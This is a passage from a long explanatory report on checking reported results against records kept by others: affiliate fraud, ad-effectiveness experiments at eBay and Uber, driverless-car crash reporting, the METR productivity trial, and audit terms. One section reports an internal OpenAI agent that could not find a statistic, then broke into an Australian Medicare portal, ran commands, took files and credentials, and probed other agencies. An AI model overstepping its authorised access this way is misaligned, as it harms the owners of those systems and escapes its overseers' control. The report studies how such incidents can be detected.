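Amarasekara and Mathrani found a fraud that exploits this, which they call conversion stealing. Someone picks genuine orders from the advertiser's database, placed by customers who came without any affiliate, and creates entries on the network's server that credit those orders to a particular affiliate. An employee of the advertiser can do this most easily. Amarasekara and Mathrani consider it the most significant risk they identified. They warn that unless a matching program's designers had this fraud in mind, the program may miss it, because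 the order numbers do appear in the advertiser's records.

To find out who caused a sale, the advertiser also needs click records. eBay used the time between cookie and purchase to estimate how much of its affiliates' credit was false. Uber later gathered all 48 billion rows of data from its tracking companies back to 2016 and looked for apps with too many clicks or odd ratios of clicks to installs. Kevin Frisch, who ran this work, described it as "not rocket science", according to Wytlabs.

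He also described malicious phone software that waits until the owner searches the app store for Uber, then reports a click on an Uber advertisement when the owner types the letter R. The download follows soon afterwards, so a check that looks only for long gaps between click and install would not catch the false click.

To find out whether customers would have bought anyway, the advertiser has to stop advertising to some people and see whether they buy less.

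### eBay turns off its search ads

In 2007, eBay temporarily stopped buying search ads from Google during a dispute between the companies. Its chief executive, Meg Whitman, said the pause had "no impact on the financials of the quarter", according to Fortune (2007). This was weak evidence that the ads did little, because many things affect a company's quarterly results and there was no similar group of customers who still saw the ads for comparison.

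eBay went on buying search ads, including ads that appeared when people searched for "eBay" itself. These looked excellent by the usual measures because many people clicked on them and each click was cheap. Consultants calculated that they earned $12.28 for every dollar spent, according to indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*. But someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already on the way there, and the free link to eBay sits just below the ad.

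During a price dispute with Microsoft, eBay stopped running ads on searches for its own name on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Visitors used the free link instead. Steven Tadelis, an economist then at eBay, used this result to get permission for larger tests, which he ran with two colleagues. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reported that ads on searches for eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit.

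The more informative test concerned ordinary searches such as "shoes", where eBay's free link might not appear on the first page. eBay turned off its Google ads in about a third of US media markets for more than two months and left them on elsewhere. If, for example, sales grew by 6% where the ads continued and by 5.5% where they stopped, the ads added about half a percent to sales. A holiday or a change in the economy would affect both groups, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them.

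eBay had believed that paid search brought in about 5% of its sales. By Tadelis's account, the actual drop was about half a percent, too small to distinguish from zero. He calculated that eBay lost about 63 cents of each dollar it spent, so a dollar of advertising brought back 37 cents. eBay had thought it was getting back about $1.50. If both figures count profit in the same way, about three-quarters of the credit went to ads for purchases that would have happened without them (1 − 0.37/1.50).

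The 63 cents is a rough estimate, and if the test can't distinguish the effect on sales from zero, eBay may have lost the whole dollar. The ads did influence people who had rarely or never shopped on eBay, but eBay spent most of the money showing ads to regular customers.

This is strong evidence about eBay itself. The test had a comparison group and covered a large part of the country, and the results embarrassed the company that employed the authors. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) also provides an outside check that the pauses took place. It uses Bing's records of who had advertised, and eBay's ads disappear from those records at the time the experimenters reported.

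The eBay result is weaker evidence about other companies, because eBay was famous and no rival was advertising on its name at the time. Rao and Simonov cite research on Bing which found that a rival's ad takes about 18% of the clicks on a search for a company's name when it is in the top position, but only 2% or 3% when it is lower. A company with such a rival may therefore have to buy an ad on its own name to keep its customers.

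The same research found that, without a rival, a company's ad raises the chance of a visit by 1.4 percentage points, whereas simply counting clicks would put the increase at 40 points. At an assumed 10 cents a click, the ad costs $4 per 100 searches and brings 1.4 additional visits. The advertiser therefore pays about $2.86 for each additional visit, rather than the 10 cents it thinks it is paying.

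### Uber cuts its app advertising

Uber's test began by accident in early 2017, when its ads appeared on Breitbart. Frisch couldn't tell which ad network was responsible, so he began turning networks off. Cutting 10% of the spending didn't change the number of people installing the app. He then cut $100 million of the $150 million annual spending and said he "basically saw no change".

Uber's court complaint describes a similar pattern in the campaign it suspended that March. AdExchanger reports that installs credited to ads fell, while organic installs (those not credited to any ad) rose by almost exactly the same number. This fits Uber's allegation of click flooding.

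These two accounts don't cover the same spending. According to Quartz, Uber said it had paid its agency, Fetch, $82.5 million from the start of 2016 to March 2017. At Frisch's rate of $150 million a year, Uber would have spent about $188 million in that time, so more than half of the budget he describes apparently went elsewhere.

Uber's evidence is good but not as good as eBay's. Uber compared installs before and after the cuts, without leaving the ads on in some cities for comparison. It also faced a consumer boycott, #DeleteUber, around that time. If installs were recovering from the boycott just as the ads stopped, the recovery could have hidden a real loss. But it would be quite a coincidence for the recovery to match the fall in paid installs, especially since the cuts came in several steps. Uber also published its account while suing to get its money back, and no trial tested that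 account. Fetch maintained that Uber had dropped its federal claim because it knew the claim would fail, according to The Register's *Fetch calls Uber's bluff* (2018).

Even a perfect version of this test could not have proved fraud. When eBay turned off ads on its own name, the total also stayed almost unchanged, although the ads were honest and real people had clicked them. The test shows that the advertiser paid for customers it would have had anyway. Uber needed other evidence, such as impossible click counts, to argue that somebody had deceived it.

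Affiliates are harder to test because a coupon or cashback site can't easily hide an offer from half its visitors or from half the country. Haus' *Affiliate On/Off Test Reveals the Incrementality of Loyalty Sites* describes how one consumer brand instead turned off all such sites in the US. Last-click reports had ranked them among the brand's best channels, but revenue didn't change, according to Haus' *Preventing affiliate fraud with incrementality testing*. Haus sells these tests and doesn't name the brand, so this is more an illustration than evidence about affiliates in general.

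### Why advertisers seldom ran such tests

Turning ads off for a test loses sales if the ads work. Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual sales believes, as eBay did, that 5% of them come from search ads. If it turned the ads off in a third of the country for two months, it would expect to lose about $2.8 million in sales (5% × 1/3 × 2/12 × $1 billion), less whatever it saved on advertising. The marketing manager would have to explain that loss immediately, while the benefit of the test is uncertain.

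The answer may also be too imprecise to use. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 large experiments by US retailers and brokerages. For the median experiment, the range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on the research, only 10 of the 25 could detect whether the ads had any effect. Only 3 could distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50%.

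The problem is that purchases vary enormously between people, while an ad costs only a few cents per person. With two equal groups, the margin of error on the return is

1.96 × *m* × σ × √(2/*n*) / *c*,

where *m* is the profit margin, σ is the standard deviation of purchases per person, *n* is the number of people in each group and *c* is the cost of the ads per person. Lewis and Rao found that σ is commonly about 10 times the average purchase. Suppose people spend $7 on average, so that σ is $70. With a 50% margin, ads costing 14 cents per person and 500,000 people in each group, the margin of error is 98 percentage points. If this test put the return at 20%, the truth could plausibly be anything from a 78% loss to a 118% gain. To reliably tell 0% from 50%, it would need almost 4 million people in each group.

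Neither problem fully explains what companies did after the eBay study, because an advertiser can test ads on its own name cheaply and easily by pausing them from the page where it sets its bids. Rao and Simonov examined how other advertisers on Bing reacted when the study made the news in March 2013. Among companies in eBay's position, with no regular rival advertising on their name, advertising fell by only 11% relative to companies with rivals. Experiments did not measurably increase.

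Of the 395 companies that faced little competition, 72% had at some point sharply raised or cut this advertising, so they already had the data to compare their traffic before and after. Companies whose own data showed almost no benefit were just as likely to keep advertising as the others.

Rao and Simonov suggest that the reason lies in who makes the decision. A test can show that marketing managers have wasted money for years, and it can shrink their budget, so a finance director has more reason to want the result. This is an interpretation, since the study doesn't observe managers' motives, but it fits Frisch's account of Uber. He said people there didn't care much about saving $100 million and mostly asked how to reinvest it. The attitude was "just spend the budget, always spend the budget". He recommends giving the job of looking for fraud to someone with no stake in the spending.

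### When the seller runs the experiment

Experiments are now much easier to run because companies that sell ads, including Google and Meta, offer them as a service called Conversion Lift. In the basic design, the platform randomly withholds an advertiser's ads from some users and compares their purchases with those of users who could see the ads. The difference is the lift. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* tells advertisers not to confuse lift with the attributed conversions in their ordinary reports.

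A test can last from 7 to 56 days, and Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement* recommends a budget of at least $5,000 and at least 1,000 conversions. Even with 1,000 purchases, split about evenly between two equal groups, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 62 about one time in twenty, so the ads would have to raise purchases by roughly 12% to stand out from chance. Advertisers who are already satisfied with their current metrics probably have the most to learn from a test, but the same page says it isn't a good fit for them.

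Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2026) also ranks randomized experiments above every other way of measuring what ads achieve. According to PPC Land, the paper cites a May 2025 survey in which 53% of advertisers said they used calibration to reconcile conflicting results from different tools. The paper also cites a finding that companies running 15 or more experiments a year get 30% better ad performance than companies running none, though that may be partly because well-run companies do more experiments.

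Meta has also built a setting that uses lift test results to predict whose purchases will be incremental and aims ads at those people. But a Meta representative told AdExchanger that "no one can actually know which individual conversions are incremental". An experiment can show that ads caused about 150 of 1,000 purchases without showing which 150.

Random assignment accounts for customers who would have bought anyway, but lift tests bring back the older conflict of interest, because the company that sells the ads also assigns people to the groups, delivers the ads and reports the result. Sellforte's *Can you trust Meta Conversion Lift tests for MMM calibration?* points out that the advertiser doesn't choose the groups and that an outside analyst can't reproduce them from the standard report. It adds that companies selling rival tests have their own reasons to make advertisers distrust Meta's.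 Sellforte is also a vendor, but advertisers can confirm its point about the groups from the reports they receive.

None of this means that the platforms falsify lift tests, and the nearest recent accusation concerns ordinary reports. In August 2025, Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged in a London employment tribunal that Meta had overstated the returns on its Shops ads by 17% to 19%. According to PPC Land, he said this was partly because Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta rejected the allegations. In the statement quoted in Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’*, Meta expressed confidence in its "performance review processes", which seems to answer his complaint about losing his job rather than his claim about ad returns.

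Any one advertiser could settle that kind of dispute by comparing reported sales with its own order records. If a customer pays $100 for goods, $12 for shipping and $6 in tax, and the platform reports a sale of $118, the advertiser can see that the reported figure is 18% more than the price of the goods. It can't check a lift test this way, because its records don't show who was in which group.

An advertiser can still measure the effect of its ads itself, as eBay did, by turning them off in regions it chooses and counting the orders in its own database. Comparing a few dozen regions is usually less precise than comparing millions of individuals, and people near a boundary may see ads meant for the other side. But the advertiser relies on the platform only to stop showing the ads in those regions, and can check that it did by searching from there.

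## Checking AI results against records the developer does not keep

An advertiser can check reported sales against its customers' payment records, which affiliates cannot edit. An AI benchmark has no customers, so the only record of a test is usually the tester's own. Once a system is deployed, other people also keep records of what it does. These records are most complete for driverless cars. After a crash, the police, a hospital, an insurer and the other driver may each record what happened, and none of them works for the company that built the car.

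### Cruise's report to the regulator

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash by video call to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They didn't mention the dragging, and when they tried to show a video of it, technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to cover what happened both before and after the impact but left out the dragging. Cruise did not correct this in a second report ten days after the crash. However, it had given NHTSA a copy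 of the full video on the day of the first report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

So within a day or so of the crash, NHTSA had received the raw record that contradicted the report. A regulator that relied on the report would still have misunderstood what happened. By inference, an AI developer could mislead an evaluator in the same way by handing over thousands of transcripts with a report that omits the worst one.

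Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the case if the company breaks the terms. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty (Michelle Chapman, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*, Associated Press, 2024). California's motor-vehicle department had already revoked Cruise's license to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Losing the license probably hurt Cruise much more than the two fines.

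### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise's regulator received the data, but the company's description was wrong. When Tesla was sued, it told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla.

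The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. After Tesla repeatedly denied having it, they hired a forensic expert. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that he recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers soon after the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to the car news site Electrek, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

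By then a jury had found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to CBT News, it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, lists the appeal as pending.

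Because Tesla did not have the car, the plaintiffs had a second copy of Tesla's record of what Autopilot had done, but they had no independent record. Most AI products don't leave the customer a copy of the developer's record.

### Waymo's crashes and the people who file claims

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published the most detailed comparisons of its cars with human drivers, and others keep some of the records behind them.

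In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. They counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file, and human drivers' crashes from police reports in the same cities, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They adjusted the comparison for the kinds of places where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

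The two sets of reports count crashes differently because driverless-car companies had to report even slight bumps, whereas people often don't report crashes to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and the comparison raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction changes the result only slightly. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, a 92% reduction would shrink to about 88% (1 − 0.08 × 1.47).

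A bigger weakness is that Waymo writes the federal reports on its own crashes, as Cruise did. Waymo also supplies the number of miles, but it would have to overstate its mileage more than twelvefold to make an ordinary rate of pedestrian injuries look 92% lower. Leaving out crashes would be easier, but an injured person or a police officer could expose the omission.

Insurance claims depend less on Waymo's honesty, because the person seeking money files them. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re, where some of the authors worked, calculated how many claims human drivers in the same areas would have faced over that distance. Its data covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

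| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Against Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Injury to people | 26 | 2 | 92% |

If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to cause an injury claim, and claims occurred independently, the chance of two or fewer when 26 were expected would be about two in a billion, so luck can't explain the gap. The size of the reduction is less certain because two is such a small number. Allowing for chance alone, it could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. The two injury claims were still open when the study appeared, and people sometimes file late. Five more claims would have cut the reduction to 73%.

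Some of the human drivers had old cars, so the study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, many of which can brake automatically. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. People may be quicker to file claims against a large technology company than against an individual, which would make Waymo look less safe than it is.

Waymo was still closely involved, since its employees co-wrote the paper and it supplied the mileage and claims data. Swiss Re was Waymo's research partner, so the study was not an independent audit. But Waymo could not stop an injured cyclist from filing a claim, and Swiss Re's human baseline came from ordinary insurance business unrelated to testing driverless cars. Claims also seek money from the party allegedly responsible, so comparing them gives more information about blame than counting crashes does.

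Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so even an average human driver would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Both comparisons also cover only the software and streets of their period, so they are of little use for predicting how a later version would drive somewhere new.

### What an office can count for itself

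Companies that buy office software also hold useful records, though few have evidence as clear as a crash. A business with an AI customer-service agent knows which customers later phoned, opened another ticket or demanded a refund. A software company has the full history of its code, including the changes its staff later reversed.

Such checks matter most when a vendor charges per resolved conversation. In a hypothetical case, a vendor bills for 1,000 resolved conversations at $0.99 each. The buyer's own records show that within a week, 90 of those customers had called about the same problem, 70 had opened a new ticket and another 40 had received a refund after complaining. If all 200 were failures, the buyer paid $990 for 800 resolved conversations, or about $1.24 each.

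These refunds and repeat contacts may not all be failures. A refund can be the correct answer to a complaint, and customers also come back after talking to human staff. If 15% of those conversations lead to another contact, the AI agent's 20% is only slightly worse. The buyer's records are still valuable because they include what happened after the vendor stopped counting.

The vendor of a coding tool can count how many of its suggestions programmers accept, and the buyer's code history shows how many of those suggestions stayed in the code. Neither count shows whether the tool saved time, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without it. Programmers' own estimates of the time saved can be badly wrong, as an experiment showed in 2025.

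### Faster by their own estimate, slower by the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and use) for about five years on average.

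The programmers listed 246 tasks they already needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each took about two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Random assignment serves the same purpose here as in eBay's switch-off experiments, since it prevents people from saving AI for the tasks where it works best. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

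The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR's measure of time was not wholly independent, because the programmers reported how long each task took. But they recorded their screens while they worked, so METR could check these times. Reporting how long a task took is also much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, and comparing the two groups of tasks did not require anyone to make that estimate.

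The programmers had no obvious financial motive for the mistake. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not they used AI, and they earned nothing by claiming that AI made them faster. In affiliate marketing, by contrast, the people who supplied bad data usually profited from it. METR's result suggests that customers can also sincerely overrate a product. A vendor may accurately report a survey of satisfied programmers and still be wrong about the time saved.

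The 19% figure is now out of date. It came from 16 people who knew their projects unusually well, and the plausible range was 2% to 39%. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026, which can often do whole tasks on their own. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Measured change in time with AI | Plausible range |
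|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, programmers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Although both of the later ranges include zero, METR thought that programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than in its first trial, and that its experiment could no longer measure how much. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI.

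Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide a large benefit from AI. If ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others, it saves 25% of the time overall. If a programmer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the experiment includes only six tasks and the measured saving is about 8%.

There was also a problem with measuring time per task, which made sense when people did one task at a time. A programmer may now start several AI agents on different jobs and answer email while they run. If three jobs take an hour side by side, it isn't clear whether each took 60 minutes or 20.

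A company can avoid some of these problems because it already has records of all its work, including tasks that its programmers would never submit to a study. It could give a new tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare the features teams finish, the faults customers report and the changes teams later reverse. The vendor would not have to supply any of this data. The comparison would need many teams, since some are much more productive than others, and the company would have to avoid counting lines of code, because AI makes them so easy to produce.

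### Claims with no second record

Many safety claims concern things that no customer, insurer or police officer would see. If a developer reports that an unreleased model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, no outside record of events exists to compare with the test. The absence of an attack proves little, because nobody outside the developer has used the model. An outside evaluator can run its own test if the developer gives it access, but that creates new evidence and does not check the developer's earlier result.

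Similarly, if an AI agent ignores instructions during training, the developer's logs may be the only record. Outsiders get a record only when the agent reaches a computer the developer doesn't own, and an incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how useful that record is.

OpenAI asked an internal model, which lacked the safety measures of its public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that when the model couldn't find the figure, it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server, took internal files and left files of its own. OpenAI said the model took no records about individual patients.

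Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline based on emails that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
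| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for public reports of security problems, which is partly why nobody read it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

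### What the victim's logs can show

A web server normally logs each request with its time and the network address it came from. Depending on its settings, it may also log which files a visitor opened or created. If Services Australia still had such logs from June, it could compare them with OpenAI's account. For example, OpenAI said in its email that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. The agency could look for that file and for the requests that created it.

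That comparison works only while the logs exist, and if a breach is reported late, routine deletion may already have removed them. Services Australia heard about the breach after 83 days. An organization that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the breach, and one that keeps them for 90 days would have had a week to save them. The agency's own retention period is not public.

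Even perfect server logs would leave out most of what makes this an AI incident. They would show requests from some address, but not that a language model had sent them while trying to answer an ordinary question about skin medicines. Only OpenAI could have recorded that, along with whether the model had considered stopping, whether anyone at the company was watching, and whether the files later became part of its training data.

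A victim also sees only its own part of an agent's activity. Before turning to the Medicare portal that morning, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Each agency's logs might have contained a few odd requests that looked like the routine probing every public website receives. OpenAI could see that both sets of requests came from one agent working on one task.

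The two sides' records would be most useful where OpenAI's accounts seem to differ. In its first email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials such as passwords. Stanciuc's article on the company's later apology says the agent stole login credentials from the Medicare site. OpenAI may have learned more by then, or the two accounts may use "credentials" differently. The server's logs might settle this if they recorded which files the agent opened. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released its logs when Martin (2026) looked into the case in late September for *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*.

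Outside researchers found old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive and argued that the site let any visitor in without a password, so the agent might not have needed to hack anything. Their reading was reasonable, but archived code can't show what a particular visitor did on the site. Three days after Martin's article, OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

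Another outside record, kept by a service that scans web addresses, was more useful. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched the service's public records and found signs that agents had probed several sites in May and June, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and a university library in New Mexico. Transluce linked the agents to OpenAI, which said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. The discovery was partly luck, because the service was not set up to monitor AI agents and recorded only the activity that happened to pass through it.

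Victims can't rely on such luck. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave. It also calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by rereading its own logs after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. OpenAI deserves credit for this review, which also shows how little the victims could have found on their own. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorized contact with Australian government systems and found none. That may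 well be true, but to check it, an agency would have to search its own logs for an unknown visitor on an unknown date.

Australia plans to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Such a duty could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email. It would have done less to shorten the preceding 54 days, when the evidence was in OpenAI's logs but, as far as the public record shows, nobody had noticed it.

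## Audit rights, who pays the auditor, and what follows a finding

No outsider had a right to search OpenAI's logs for signs of the Medicare breach. An audit right, granted by contract or by law, lets an outsider inspect a company's private records. Its value depends on its wording, on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what the company loses if the auditor finds a problem.

### Six terms of an audit clause

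A clause can look strict and still miss the record that matters. At a minimum it has to settle six things.

| Term | What the clause should fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | The original logs, by name, including discarded test runs | The company hands over a summary, such as Facebook's average viewing time |
| Retention | How long the company keeps the logs, and a ban on deleting them during a dispute | Phunware destroyed its placement logs |
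| Notice | How much warning the company gets, with some surprise checks | The company behaves well only while the auditor is watching |
| Access to raw data | A copy of the logs, or the right to search the originals | Tuzhilin judged Google's click filters mostly from what Google showed him |
| Publication | What the auditor may publish, and who receives the full report | Only the company learns of the problem |
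| Penalty | What the company loses, and who can enforce it | The company treats a bad finding as a business expense |

These terms depend on each other. A right to search the logs is of little use if the company may delete them before the auditor arrives. For AI, the records should also include a list of every test started, so that the auditor knows which transcripts to ask for.

### Who catches which affiliates

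An affiliate programme already has something like a permanent auditor in the manager who decides which affiliates to accept and expel. The advertiser can give this job to its own staff, to the affiliate network, or to an independent firm that manages programmes for several advertisers. Edelman and Brandi compared how well the three arrangements kept cheats out.

In February and March 2012, researchers used software to load more than 2 million web pages in ordinary browsers, looking for fraud against all 4,523 advertisers on the three largest US networks. They found 4,815 affiliates cheating 2,446 advertisers. For about 62% of advertisers, they could tell who managed the programme from the email address that the advertiser gave affiliates for questions.

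Edelman and Brandi looked for four practices. Network contracts typically banned two of them, cookie stuffing and adware, software that watches a shopper's browsing and opens an affiliate link when the shopper visits an advertiser. The other two, typosquatting and loyalty software, were borderline because standard contracts did not mention them. Typosquatters register misspellings of an advertiser's web address and send visitors on through an affiliate link. Loyalty software promises shoppers points or rebates and opens the affiliate link automatically. Some managers defended both practices, but Edelman and Brandi argue that they cost advertisers commission on sales the advertisers would have made anyway.

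| Practice | Status | Network-run programmes, compared with in-house | Independently managed programmes, compared with in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adware | Clear violation | 31% less | No clear difference |
| Cookie stuffing | Clear violation | No clear difference | 44% less |
| Typosquatting | Borderline | 40% more | No clear difference |
| Loyalty software | Borderline | No clear difference | No clear difference |

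The percentages come from converting the study's coefficients in the usual way for its type of statistical model, although Edelman and Brandi describe the coefficients as extra cases per advertiser.

They conclude that outside specialists are best at removing clear violators and in-house staff are better on borderline cases. The data supports this, though the networks' advantage on the two clear violations combined is statistically weak, and the in-house advantage comes entirely from typosquatting. Typosquatting was by far the most common of the four kinds of abuse, so network-run programmes had more abuse overall.

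Advertisers in the study also chose their own managers, so it wasn't an experiment. Edelman and Brandi did find little sign that advertisers took fraud into account when choosing, but they estimate that the software found at most a tenth of the fraud.

They attribute this to a difference in what makes the two kinds of abuse hard to stop. Adware is hard to find, and a network has the best information because it sees what each affiliate does across all its advertisers. Stopping typosquatting depends on being willing to refuse the traffic, and a network has less reason to refuse it because it earns a percentage of the commission, while the advertiser's own staff usually have salaries and some stake in the company's profit.

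### What a network loses by expelling a cheat

Suppose an affiliate earns $1,000 a month in commission from each of 40 advertisers, and the network charges the advertisers 30% on top. The network then gets undisputed proof that the affiliate is cheating one of them. Expelling the affiliate from that one programme costs the network $300 a month, but the other 39 advertisers go on paying a known cheat. Expelling it from all 40 costs the network $12,000 a month. Edelman and Brandi write in *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud*, a summary of the study, that many networks chose the first option.

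The same incentive affects how hard a network looks for fraud. LinkShare gave awards to its fastest-growing affiliates, and three times in a row it had to take the award back because the winner was stuffing cookies. No public document shows that it refunded the advertisers. Employees may also have had their own reasons to ignore fraud. Dunning told the FBI that he paid a 10% fee to an account manager at Commission Junction who gave him inside information, but the court files contain nothing more about this.

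On the other hand, a network that tolerates fraud can lose its clients, as Commission Junction did when eBay ended their seven-year relationship. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) uses an economic model to conclude that advertising networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Google runs such a network and hosts the paper on its research site, but some evidence supports the paper's conclusion. Google's affiliate network, which has since closed, had less than half as much adware and cookie stuffing per advertiser as LinkShare.

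Both views can be right. Competition punishes a network for fraud that its clients discover and recognize as fraud. It does less about a practice like typosquatting, which some clients were willing to defend.

By inference, an AI auditor that depends on the developer for its fees would be in the same position as an affiliate network. It would probably be reliable in checking whether the developer had published a required document, but less reliable in judging whether the developer was right to leave 20 failed runs out of a score. It is harder to find an equivalent for the advertiser's in-house staff, because a developer's own employees work for the company being audited. The nearest is a technical expert on the staff of a regulator or a large customer.

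### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included sensible safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees.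 Auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them, according to 3ie, an organization that funded the work, for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, not from the factory.
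3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
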